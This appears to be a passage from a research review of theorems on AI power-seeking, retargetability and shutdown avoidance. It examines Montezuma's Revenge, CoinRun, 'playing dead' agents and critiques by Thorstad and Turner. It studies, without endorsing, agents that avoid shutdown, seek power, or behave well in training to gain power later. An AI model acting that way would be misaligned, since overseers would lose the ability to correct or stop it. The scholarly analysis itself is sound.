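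When Gallow posted a draft online, one reader objected that most random goals would make it valuable to gain control over the future early on. Gallow replied that any two complete plans are still equally likely to be preferred. He said that more plans begin with gaining power but that those plans leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger. The reader answered that equal odds between complete plans don't determine which first move is more likely. The reader was right, because in the example with five prizes, four of the five plans begin with waiting even though any two prizes are equally likely to be preferred.

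Other readers of the draft questioned the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent, since worlds can share features. Suppose one shop sells two almost identical shades of grey paint and another sells black and white. If Sia's desires for the four colours are independent and identically distributed, each shop has her favourite half the time. If she instead always values the two greys equally, the second shop has it two-thirds of the time. Goals that people can describe usually give similar outcomes similar value, so assuming independence probably understates how useful the ability to make large changes is.

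Gallow also assumes that each world includes the act Sia chose. He thinks a realistic model must allow for the possibility that she wants to calculate digits of π and dislikes taking time off to acquire resources. Under this assumption, two acts never lead to the same world, so neither act's set of lotteries can include the other's. Of Tarsney's four relations, only permuted inclusion could still apply, and it is only weakly convergent. The Pac-Man example involved the same distinction, since the player could care about screens or about button presses. Tarsney's stronger results require agents that can regard an outcome as the same however they reached it.

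### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that might gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximizer can have no better position than this, whatever its goals. Absolute power is almost certainly unattainable, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

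Suppose an agent can choose between two options. It can use a machine that delivers the prize it requests 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time, or it can rule out one prize and toss a coin between the other two. If utilities are independent and uniform, a random agent chooses the machine about 98% of the time. An easy-to-please agent still does better by ruling out the bad prize, but only slightly, with an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.99, so the two kinds of agent now barely disagree.

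Tarsney makes an exception to this argument for agents whose prospects are already very good without seeking power, and for cases where seeking it requires a large sacrifice. If future AI agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power and trying for more is risky, he expects convergence to be of relatively little use in predicting their behaviour.

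An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, regardless of the outcome. Tarsney thinks allowing for such preferences would rule out absolute convergence, since a strong enough aversion can outweigh any advantage. The weak and strict results might survive if an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. That assumption is natural for someone who knows nothing about the agent, but less so for a developer who trained it to avoid seeking power.

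Even absolute power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any of them could get any other topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power in his sense would also disempower others.

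## Montezuma's Revenge: decision-makers that are not optimal

The optimal Pac-Man player and Tarsney's random agent both choose the best available option for whatever goal they have. Trained systems often don't. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable if rearranging one of its inputs, such as a reward function, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. This condition covers procedures that choose badly and even some that choose at random.

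The first example is a simplified Pac-Man, like the earlier one, that can end in immediate death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A player who picks the ending with the highest utility chooses death in two of them and fruit in the other four.

The 2021 theorems already covered this count. The new step is to treat the utility function as one kind of *parameter*, θ, and to study only how the choice changes with θ. Let A be the set containing death, and let B be the set containing the cherry and the apple. Then p(A | θ) is the probability that the procedure chooses death when its parameter is θ, and p(B | θ) is the probability that it chooses fruit. A parameter θ *favours* B if p(B | θ) is greater than p(A | θ).

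### Simple and multiple retargetability

A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. For the utility maximizer, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this, as in the 2021 proof. No permutation works in the other direction, because four arrangements favour fruit, only two favour death, and a permutation can't turn four different arrangements into two.

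Simple retargetability guarantees that at least as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A, which is the sense of "most" in the 2021 theorems. *Multiple retargetability* gives a stronger guarantee. A procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, we can choose n permutations that meet three conditions whenever we apply them to members that favour A:

1. Every permutation produces a parameter that favours B.
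2. Every parameter produced belongs to Θ, the set of parameters under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 states that if a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. To prove this, suppose k members of an orbit favour A. As in the 2021 proof, each permutation gives each of these members its own partner that favours B. By the third condition, the n groups of partners don't overlap, so at least n × k members favour B. In the Pac-Man example, k is 2 and n is also 2, because death can trade places with the cherry or with the apple. The resulting four partners are all the arrangements that favour fruit.

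The theorem settles whether more swaps imply a stronger tendency, which the 2021 paper left open. In the eight-state environment, an agent can stay forever in the terminal state or in any of three other states. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for an agent that maximizes average reward, avoiding shutdown is therefore better under at least three times as many reward functions as shutdown is, in every orbit. In the orbit of 1,680 reward functions from the Pac-Man section, avoiding shutdown is better under 1,210 and shutdown is better under 321.

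Theorem 3.6 has no condition on how many outcomes A and B contain. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death if the number is 1 and fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the outcome from death to fruit, so five settings lead to fruit and one leads to death. If the procedure picked death for the numbers 1 to 4, it would not be retargetable from death to fruit, even though there would still be two kinds of fruit and one kind of death. Having more outcomes on one side matters only if the procedure has no built-in bias towards the other side.

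### Maximizers, minimizers and a stubborn picker

Another theorem applies to every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, even if the procedure doesn't prefer higher utilities. If B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that produce those copies leave the full set of options unchanged, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. The table gives the probability of death for several procedures in the Pac-Man example. Each column covers two of the six arrangements.

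| Procedure | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer: picks the highest utility | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimizer: picks the lowest utility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann chooser: usually picks higher utilities | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Satisficer: picks at random among endings worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random picker: ignores utilities | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
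| Stubborn picker: always picks death | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximizer, the minimizer and the Boltzmann chooser (which weights each ending by the exponential of its utility) all favour death in two arrangements and fruit in four. The satisficer favours fruit in two arrangements and is evenly split in the other four.

The random picker trivially satisfies the definition of retargetability. It chooses fruit two-thirds of the time whatever the parameter is, so no parameter makes death more likely than fruit, and there is nothing for the permutations to reverse. A picker that always chose the apple would pass for the same reason. The stubborn picker fails because every parameter makes death more likely than fruit and no permutation changes that.

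The result requires only that one side has more outcomes and that the choice isn't fixed on the other side. The decision-maker needs neither skill at choosing nor a goal. The minimizer always gets the worst ending by its own utility function, yet it survives in four of the six arrangements. The random picker has no goal and usually survives.

This makes the theorem very general, but it also weakens what "tends to seek power" implies. Turner and Tadepalli use "tends" for a count over parameters and "seeks power" for moving to positions from which an agent could achieve more on average. The random picker tends to seek power in this sense because two of the three endings require survival, so anyone who saw it survive would learn nothing about what it was trying to do.

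The examples assume that even the random picker is competent enough to reach the ending it selects. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player who pressed buttons at random would probably run into a ghost early on.

### First moves and final screens

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari adventure game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are rare, so a learning system can play for a long time without any sign that it is doing well. Turner and Tadepalli use the game to examine which decision procedures would lead the player out of the first room as the rewards vary.

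The analysis begins with the first move, when the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose each reward function assigns a number directly to each action, and a greedy procedure takes the action with the highest reward. Four of the five actions are not "down", so the procedure is 4-retargetable away from "down".

The same result provably holds for a simple learner that tries actions over 100 trials, remembers the rewards, and then settles on the action that looked best. If it explores on a fifth of its trials, it overlooks the best action with probability at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. Its choices are therefore close enough to the maximizer's for the count to apply to it too.

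Suppose every first move except "down" kills the player. The greedy procedure still picks another move for most reward functions, so the player tends to die. But a procedure that is retargetable over later outcomes, such as which room the player ends up in, tends to go down the ladder, because a dead player can't reach most of those outcomes. Retargetability over actions and retargetability over outcomes therefore tend to lead to opposite moves. The earlier contrast between goals about button presses and goals about screens depended on the same difference.

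Turner and Tadepalli treat the screen after 1,000 steps of the game as the outcome, and make the reward depend only on that screen. O_leave is the set of final screens that the player can produce only by leaving the first room, and O_stay is the set of all other reachable final screens. O_leave is far larger because it includes views of other rooms and many more combinations of points and items.

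Consider a maximizer that always reaches the final screen with the highest reward. We can swap every screen in O_stay with a different screen in O_leave, then do the same with a fresh batch from O_leave, and continue until too few screens remain for a full batch. The number of full batches is

n = ⌊|O_leave| / |O_stay|⌋

where the vertical bars count the screens in each set and the outer brackets round down. By Theorem 3.6, at least n times as many members of each orbit favour leaving as favour staying. The paper gives no actual count of screens, but if there were 2,000 in O_stay and a million in O_leave, then n would be 500. The true tendency to leave could be stronger still, because a player who leaves and comes back can finish on a screen in O_stay.

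These reward functions can give any number to any screen, and Turner and Tadepalli note that a typical one would look like random noise to a person. They also analyse reward functions that a designer might plausibly write, which give a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet in the player's final inventory. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while a player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's value can therefore be swapped with the value of any of three other items, and the guaranteed ratio is 3 when all the values are positive.

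The ratio falls from a potentially enormous number to 3, although the game and the maximizer are the same. Both figures are lower bounds, so leaving may be best far more often than the theorem guarantees. But the guaranteed ratio depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a goal.

### DQN and Go-Explore

The maximizer finds the screen with the highest reward by searching every possible sequence of 1,000 moves, which no real system could do. A reinforcement learning algorithm has to discover outcomes by playing, so it can't learn to pursue a reward it never encounters.

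DQN, an algorithm published in 2015 that learned to play many Atari games, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never collected even the first key, which the player needs to leave the first room. If rewards come only from items, DQN receives zero reward at every step, whether a sword is worth 5 or 5,000. Its training is therefore the same under every such reward function and always produces a player that stays in the first room. Like the stubborn picker, DQN is not retargetable here. This conclusion rests on the published score, because Turner and Tadepalli did not train DQN with different item values themselves.

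They next imagine an algorithm that can also explore three rooms to the right. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They reason that an algorithm of this kind would stay only if the key were worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would send it out to fetch the sword. (An algorithm that could reliably get both items would leave without any swap, because a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone.)

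Go-Explore, published in 2021, solved the game by remembering places it had reached and returning to them to explore further. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to explore well with item-based rewards too, and therefore to be even more retargetable. This is reasonable for an algorithm designed for exploration, but they report no experiment retraining it with different rewards.

The comparison is good evidence that retargetability over distant outcomes requires some ability, but it doesn't show that ability is enough. A program that played the whole game flawlessly but always went for the same sword would be far more capable than DQN and just as impossible to redirect.

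### From capable training to power-seeking agents

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms often become more impressive because people can retarget them more easily. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to the starting state of Montezuma's Revenge and 0 to every other state. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If the reward is instead at the end of the game, only an algorithm that explores extremely well will learn to finish. A method that can train agents for many tasks is more useful than one that can train them for a single task, and it is also more retargetable.

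This is convincing for training methods, since a method that can train agents for many tasks is nearly the same thing as a retargetable one. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli used the idea to explain why trained agents didn't resist their designers. They argued that no choice of reward function could make the agents of the time keep themselves running against people's wishes, because the agents could not learn action sequences that complex, just as DQN could not learn the sequence needed to leave the first room.

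In a step it describes as more speculative, the paper suggests that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different reward functions would instil different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If that is right, the paper argues, the theory predicts that for most reward functions, advanced reinforcement learning will produce agents that tend to seek power. The paper's conclusion is worded more strongly than this passage, predicting that agents from sufficiently advanced training "will tend to seek power over the world".

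Theorem 3.6 doesn't establish that prediction, because it would apply only if rearranging the reward function switched the trained agent from outcomes that don't require power over people to outcomes that do. Nobody has proved this for a real training method. The Montezuma's Revenge analysis doesn't bear directly on the prediction, since leaving a room takes nothing from anyone else. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) groups the 2022 results with those about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and distinguishes all of these from results about achieving power.

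Thorstad also objects that theorems of this type assume very little about the people who design AI systems. He wants to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will make. He argues that the existence of many undesirable reward functions shows at most that designers must use some judgement, and that a separate argument is needed to show that good choices are hard to make.

The definition of multiple retargetability leaves room for designers' choices, because the set Θ can exclude reward functions that nobody would use. But excluding them makes the second condition harder to meet, since a permutation may turn a plausible reward function into an excluded one. In the Pac-Man example, if designers would never make death worth less than fruit, both remaining arrangements favour death, so the tendency to survive disappears. Turner and Tadepalli's examples don't answer the objection,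 because Θ contains every reward function over screens, or every set of positive values for the items.

### Goals as inputs

The theorem applies to a system with broad ability that takes its goal as an input, such as the route planner in the town with the one-way ferry. Suppose someone at home enters the address of one of the town's four other places, and treat that address as the parameter. The planner returns the ferry for the island, and the road for the square, the bakery or the pool. The island can be swapped with any of the other three, so the planner is 3-retargetable from the ferry to the road. For three of the four addresses, its directions leave the traveller able to go anywhere else.

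The 3-to-1 count describes how the planner's answers are spread over its possible inputs. If a traveller types in the island, the planner directs them to the ferry, and the count doesn't make that any less likely. To predict the next answer, we need to know the next address. If all the town's residents spend their weekends on the island, the planner may recommend the ferry most of the time.

If nobody types in an address, the theorem makes no prediction, because p(X | θ) is undefined without a θ. The nearest case in the paper is training with a reward of zero everywhere. Every rearrangement of zeros is the same reward function, so no permutation can change the result. Turner and Tadepalli note that without a reward signal, learned policies tend to stay in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and they exclude this case from their analysis of learning algorithms. In such cases, the system's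 behavior depends on its defaults rather than on how many outcomes it could reach.

In the analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Suppose a company trains a player to fetch the sword. The process is retargetable because, with different item values, it would have trained a player to fetch the torch instead. But the finished player may go for the sword whatever anyone tells it, just as the self-driving van heads for the pool. The count then covers the players the company could have trained, not ways of redirecting the one it did train.

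The route planner is the opposite case because the policy itself is retargetable. Even if a factory makes only route planners, each one accepts any address, so the count covers the requests that its users could make. A trained player with a fixed goal reflects one choice of reward function, made before anyone used it, whereas a planner may receive thousands of different addresses, so the rarer ones will come up too.

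### Exceptions and open problems

Turner and Tadepalli list situations in which the results are "not concerning or not applicable". In one, the AI system is aligned with human interests. People might want a robotic mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation, for example. In another, the system's decision-making isn't retargetable, as with the stubborn picker. They also include systems that are retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes. They consider these less worrying but also less useful in practice, presumably because people usually want a result and don't mind which actions produce it.

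Some of the mathematics is also unfinished. The theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply it to partly observable environments with infinitely many states. They also conjecture that if a procedure approaches one with this kind of tendency, it will usually show the same tendency after finitely many steps. One example is value iteration, a standard method that computes an optimal policy by repeatedly improving its estimates of how good each state is. If the conjecture holds, value iteration would tend to produce power-seeking policies even if stopped before it reaches the optimum.

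## A trained agent offered shutdown: from counting goals to predicting behaviour

Designers choose reward functions for a purpose, and training rules out many goals before anyone tries to shut the agent down. A count over every possible reward function therefore ignores much of what people know about the agent. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals that training leaves open. They prove that, under several assumptions, most of these goals still favour avoiding shutdown when the agent meets a new situation.

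### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the visited states are the best ones available. The set includes the designers' reward function and many others, because reward functions that match in the visited states can still differ in the rest.

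Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and co-authors trained an agent to collect a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same moves. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct.

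Predicting the agent's behaviour from the compatible set requires two assumptions. The first is that training gives the agent a goal, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours. Krakovna and Kramar treat this goal as a reward function. A route planner waiting for an address doesn't satisfy this assumption, however well it navigates. The second assumption is that training picks the goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.

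### Swapping the reward for shutdown

The trained agent now arrives in a state it has never seen. One action shuts it down. The other actions lead to more unfamiliar states, and none of them leads back to a state from training. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any compatible reward function under which shutting down is optimal.
2. Choose a *recurrent* state, which the agent can reach and then keep returning to forever. The agent collects this state's reward repeatedly but collects the shutdown state's reward only once.
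3. Add up the agent's visits to the recurrent state, discounting later ones. If the total is more than 1, shutdown can be optimal only if the shutdown state has the larger reward.
4. Swap the two rewards. The larger one now belongs to the state the agent can revisit, so avoiding shutdown is better.
5. The swap changes only states that the agent never visited in training, so the new reward function is still in the compatible set.

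If n recurrent states pass the test in step 3, there are n such swaps. Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem then implies that at least n compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours shutdown, a share of at least n/(n + 1). More states pass the test as the agent becomes more patient. A state the agent can enter immediately and stay in passes at any discount rate γ above 0, but one that takes five steps to reach passes only if γ is above about 0.72.

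Step 5 needs a further condition, and it is enough that no action available in training leads to an unvisited state. If an action that the agent passed up in training does lead to one, giving that state a large reward could make the agent's training behaviour suboptimal, and the new reward function would then no longer belong to the set.

Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar building can either shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there for good. The rewards 10, 4, 2 and 1 can go to these four options in 24 ways. When γ is 0.5, staying in a room is worth twice as much as visiting it once, so shutdown is best only if it has the 10. This is true in 6 of the 24 arrangements, the quarter that the theorem allows when n is 3. When γ is 0.95, staying is worth twenty times as much as a single visit. Shutdown is then never best, because even with the 10 it is worth less than staying in a room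 with a reward of 4.

Much of this depends on the agent receiving the shutdown state's reward only once. In the 2021 theorems of Turner and colleagues, an agent in a terminal state receives that state's reward on every later step. Under that rule, shutdown in this building would be best in 6 of the 24 arrangements at any discount rate. The table also includes a case in which every reward is 11 lower.

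| Rewards to arrange | Shutdown state pays | γ | Shutdown is best in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 2, 1 | Once | 0.5 | 6 of 24 |
| 10, 4, 2, 1 | Once | 0.95 | 0 of 24 |
| 10, 4, 2, 1 | On every step | 0.5 or 0.95 | 6 of 24 |
| −1, −7, −9, −10 | Once | 0.95 | 24 of 24 |

In the last row, every room gives the robot a negative reward on each step, so a patient robot shuts down to stop the losses. Krakovna and Kramar exclude this case by assuming that no reward is negative. But if training never involves anything like shutdown, subtracting 11 from every reward leaves the agent's best training actions unchanged. We then couldn't tell from its training behaviour whether its rewards are mostly positive or mostly negative, which in this model determines whether it accepts shutdown.

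### A random draw from what is left

The assumption that an agent draws its goal at random from the compatible set is harder to defend than the idea of the set itself. CoinRun is good evidence that training can leave the goal undetermined. But the agent ran to the end of the level, extending a simple rule that had worked in training. Most reward functions in the compatible set assign unrelated numbers to screens the agent has never seen, and an agent that had drawn one of these at random would have had no particular reason to do so.

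In 2024, Turner endorsed a comparison that illustrates the same problem. Suppose a network learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. Of all the functions that fit those examples, only a tiny share give the right answer to even half of the other sums, so a count of functions predicts that the network will fail on new sums. In practice such networks do generalize, because learning favours some of the functions that fit the data over others, and counting does not account for this. The comparison was a criticism of a different counting argument, about AI systems that deceive their trainers, but it applies equally to a uniform draw from the compatible set.

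Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and ask for work that relaxes them. One assumption is that the agent never encountered the shutdown state in training. If developers include shutdowns in training and the agent learns to accept them, the swap in step 4 may produce a reward function that no longer fits the agent's training behaviour. The proof would then fail, though an unfamiliar way of being shut down might still count as a new state.

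They also assume that the agent can't return to any state it knows from training. If a cleaning robot in a new building can still reach rooms like those it learned to clean, the goal it learned applies there, and shutting down would leave the rooms dirty. This is a more direct reason to avoid shutdown, and it doesn't depend on counting unfamiliar states. But it applies only if the robot learned to value clean rooms, rather than to clean until someone tells it to stop.

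### When the situation changes only a little

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting would still accept it in a similar one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. An environment counts as safe if every policy close enough to optimal reaches one of these states within N steps on average.

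A *bisimulation metric* measures how similar two states are. Two states are close if each action earns about the same reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. The theorem implies that every safe environment has a margin around it. If a new environment is within that margin, policies close enough to optimal there reach a safe state within N + 1 steps on average, provided that no unsafe state in the new environment closely resembles a safe one.

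Without this condition, the result can fail after an arbitrarily small change. As a counterexample, Gunter and colleagues add a "playing dead" state, in which the agent earns almost nothing, as it would after shutdown. One action there gives the agent a small chance, δ, of escaping on each step. If δ is 0.001, an agent that keeps trying will escape after about 1,000 steps on average and go back to what it was doing. They compare this to digital organisms that appeared to play dead in experiments on simulated evolution.

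They describe the behaviour as deceptive, but the altered environment also sends every route to the real shutdown state into the imitation. No policy there can shut down for good, so the agent never chooses a fake shutdown over a real one. The example is closer to a broken off switch and an agent with a reason to exploit the fault.

The definition of safety is also weak. An agent that resists shutdown for a while still counts as safe if it shuts down eventually. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step would make any environment safe in this sense. If N were a million, this would be a tiny change, and the agent might have plenty of time to do harm. They also warn that the margin in the theorem may be too small to cover the changes people care about.

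A separate result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model, and needs no reward function. The states include the model's internal numerical representation of its input, and the actions are the pieces of text it can produce. If the model usually shuts down in testing, and its inputs in deployment are close enough to those in testing, the result limits how much the probability of shutdown can fall. Developers could in principle estimate the probability of shutdown in testing by running the model many times. The bound depends on how smoothly the model's output changes with its input, so it applies whether or not the model has a goal.

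These results are compatible with the theorem about trained agents because they cover different situations. Krakovna and Kramar assume a situation from which the agent can reach nothing familiar, while Gunter and colleagues assume one that has barely changed. Many real deployments probably fall between the two, where neither theorem applies.

### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

In the 2026 paper that separates goal realization from goal pursuit, Thorstad raises three objections to the 2021 theorems, one of which he calls *premise shifting*. He is testing Joe Carlsmith's argument that people will build powerful AI agents, that some of these will seek power over humans, and that this could permanently disempower humanity. A theorem about shutdown supports a late step in this argument. It helps to answer the objection that people could just switch off a system that is already trying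 to take control, but it gives no reason to expect a system to try to take control.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Thorstad makes the same complaint about Krakovna and Kramar's result. He also borrows three meanings of disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales: AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, people might lose the power to build flourishing lives, or people might lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization. An agent that disables its off switch and then spends decades sorting stock in a warehouse has defied its owners, but it hasn't disempowered humanity in any of these ways.

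Gunter and colleagues give the best reason to care about shutdown anyway, although they don't present it as a reply to Thorstad. If an agent seeks power in other ways but accepts shutdown, the damage is likely to be limited, because people would switch it off when they noticed. An agent that avoids shutdown removes this safeguard.

This is persuasive, and Thorstad calls shutdown avoidance an important part of the larger argument. But losing a safeguard is dangerous only if the agent would otherwise do something that people need to stop. The theorems about shutdown don't show that it would. That needs a separate argument, so the objection succeeds. Tarsney is careful to say at the outset that he isn't defending the whole argument from power-seeking to catastrophic risk.

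### Dreamland

The objection from *threat durability* is that a danger matters less if there is an easy fix. Thorstad takes the eight-state environment and replaces the shutdown state with a large network he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state there to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each Dreamland state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

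If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. The 2021 theorems then imply that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, rewards are independent uniform draws, and the agent maximizes average reward. Entering Dreamland is then optimal about 97% of the time, compared with 24% for the single shutdown state it replaced.

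Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, they must also accept that people could deal with the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see all the dreams as much the same and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for the second answer, so his published objection already includes the idea that similar states should count as one.

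If all 100 dreams always have the same reward, we can count them as one state. Dreamland is then equivalent to the original shutdown state, and the figure falls from 97% back to 24%. The metric that Gunter and colleagues use gives a precise rule for merging states, which is to count two as one when the distance between them is zero. But that distance depends on the rewards. If every dream has a different reward, no two dreams are equivalent, so we can't use the rule to decide which states to merge until we know something about the goal.

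A stronger reply, constructed here, is to consider only goals about the world outside the machine. Suppose an agent's goal depends only on how many paperclips it leaves behind, from 0 to 10. Shutting down leaves none, and so does every state in Dreamland, whereas an agent that keeps working can leave any number. If the eleven numbers all have different values, working is strictly better in 10 of every 11 arrangements of those values. In the rest, 0 is the best number, and the agent can achieve it either way. Adding more states to Dreamland doesn't change this proportion, because they leave no paperclips either.

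Telling an agent with this kind of goal about Dreamland would not fix the problem. This reply assumes something about the agent's goals, and Thorstad could fairly say that this was his point. The assumption is reasonable for agents that people train to get things done in the world, if those agents have goals. But it means that the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from what such goals are about, and the number of states in a model is a poor guide to that tendency.

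### Values an agent might have had

Thorstad calls the remaining objection the *motivational inertness* of rearranged values. His example is an agent with the shutdown-favouring reward function from the Pac-Man section, which he writes as (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), with the shutdown state first. Swapping the 3 with the 1 of a right-hand state would make the agent go right, and swapping it with the 2 of a left-hand state would make it go left. Shutdown is worse than some other ending in 1,210 of the 1,680 rearrangements, but the agent acts on the values it actually has, which none of those 1,210 describes.

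So the count has to be about agents that could easily have existed instead. On this reading, a slightly different design or training environment would have produced one of the rearrangements, and an agent accepts shutdown only by luck. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Different parents and a different upbringing might have changed him, but he doesn't think they could easily have reversed those two numbers. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, a crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, but he is no more likely to commit one.

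One reply is that a count of goals is a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the agent. Tarsney similarly uses symmetric distributions to express ignorance about goals, but the application to Thorstad's objection is this report's own. Suppose the starting odds are 4 to 1 that an agent will avoid shutdown in deployment, and it then accepts shutdown in a test. If agents that would accept shutdown in deployment pass this test ten times as often as agents that wouldn't, the odds become 4 to 10, or about a 29% chance that the agent will avoid shutdown. If both kinds of agent pass equally often, for example because they behave well whenever someone is watching, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

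This defends the count only as a weak first guess. Developers know a lot about how they trained an agent, and ignoring that knowledge is not the same as lacking it. Where the evidence is poor, the starting odds and the choice of what to count matter more.

Krakovna and Kramar published a better reply three years before Thorstad's 2026 paper. They limit the possible rearrangements to those that change only the values of states that training never covered. Thorstad's upbringing presumably covered theft and kindness to strangers, so the reversed values would not have fitted it. The remaining disagreement is about how a learned goal extends to situations unlike any in training. Thorstad expects it to carry over from similar cases, whereas a uniform draw does not assume this. In CoinRun the goal did carry over, but it was based on the wrong feature of the training levels. Someone could have foreseen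 this failure by listing the simple goals that fitted those levels, but counting reward functions would have helped little.

Thorstad accepts that goals can misgeneralize but thinks the range of likely errors narrows as training becomes broader. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that the model can recognize the moral problem, but much weaker evidence about how a system would act in a long task with real tools, because a system can know that an action is wrong and still take it.

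*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an argument that does not depend on counting goals. It starts with a system that has broad, misaligned goals and understands that its supervisors penalize bad behaviour. Such a system would behave well in training so that it could gain power later. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals behind that behaviour. The argument explains how training could strengthen the values that Thorstad considers unlikely, but it assumes that the system already has them.

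### Turner on reward and on his own theorems

Turner himself later questioned the link between reward functions and goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that an agent need not come to want reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network mostly processes information about trash, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and put it away. If the robot later discovers that the button produces reward, it need not try to seize the button, because it has not been acting for the button's sake.

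One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures whose main aim is genetic fitness.

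Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy don't settle the matter either, because they typically assume that the learner explores everything. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

If this is right, counting reward functions isn't the same as counting the goals that agents would have. Swapping two numbers in the designers' reward function might change the trained agent's goals in a quite different way, or not at all. This is a serious problem for applying results about optimal policies to trained agents. It is less of a problem for Krakovna and Kramar, who cite the essay and allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. But they still have to assume that the learned goal is a random member of the compatible set, and nothing in Turner's account of training supports that assumption.

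The essay still supports instrumental convergence. It argues that an intelligent agent that cares about putting trash away would avoid becoming one that cares about reward, because the trash would then stay where it was, and that the same reasoning holds for most goals an agent might learn. This is Omohundro's earlier argument about goal preservation, which applies to an agent that already has goals.

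Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly according to the rewards its actions receive. The writer gwern had objected that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, which asks for proofs or experiments on the point. So the essay's conclusion may depend on the training method.

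Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will seek reward for its own sake. Language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a system spontaneously.

He has become more critical of his own theorems. In 2023 he wrote that both papers mistakenly treat reward as the agent's goal, the one on optimal policies strongly and the one on retargetability less so. He still thought the retargetability results were informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to, and that they might apply to realistic training. In 2024 he said both papers were about irrelevant counting arguments, and that the idea of reward-maximizing agents had led him to misdirect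 thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking.

Turner gave the harsher verdict while arguing against one prediction, that ordinary training of language models would produce systems with hidden goals of their own. He said in the same place that he still worried about people deliberately turning models into agents and instructing them to carry out large projects. In that case the goal comes from the instruction, so nobody has to infer it from a count of the goals that training might have produced.

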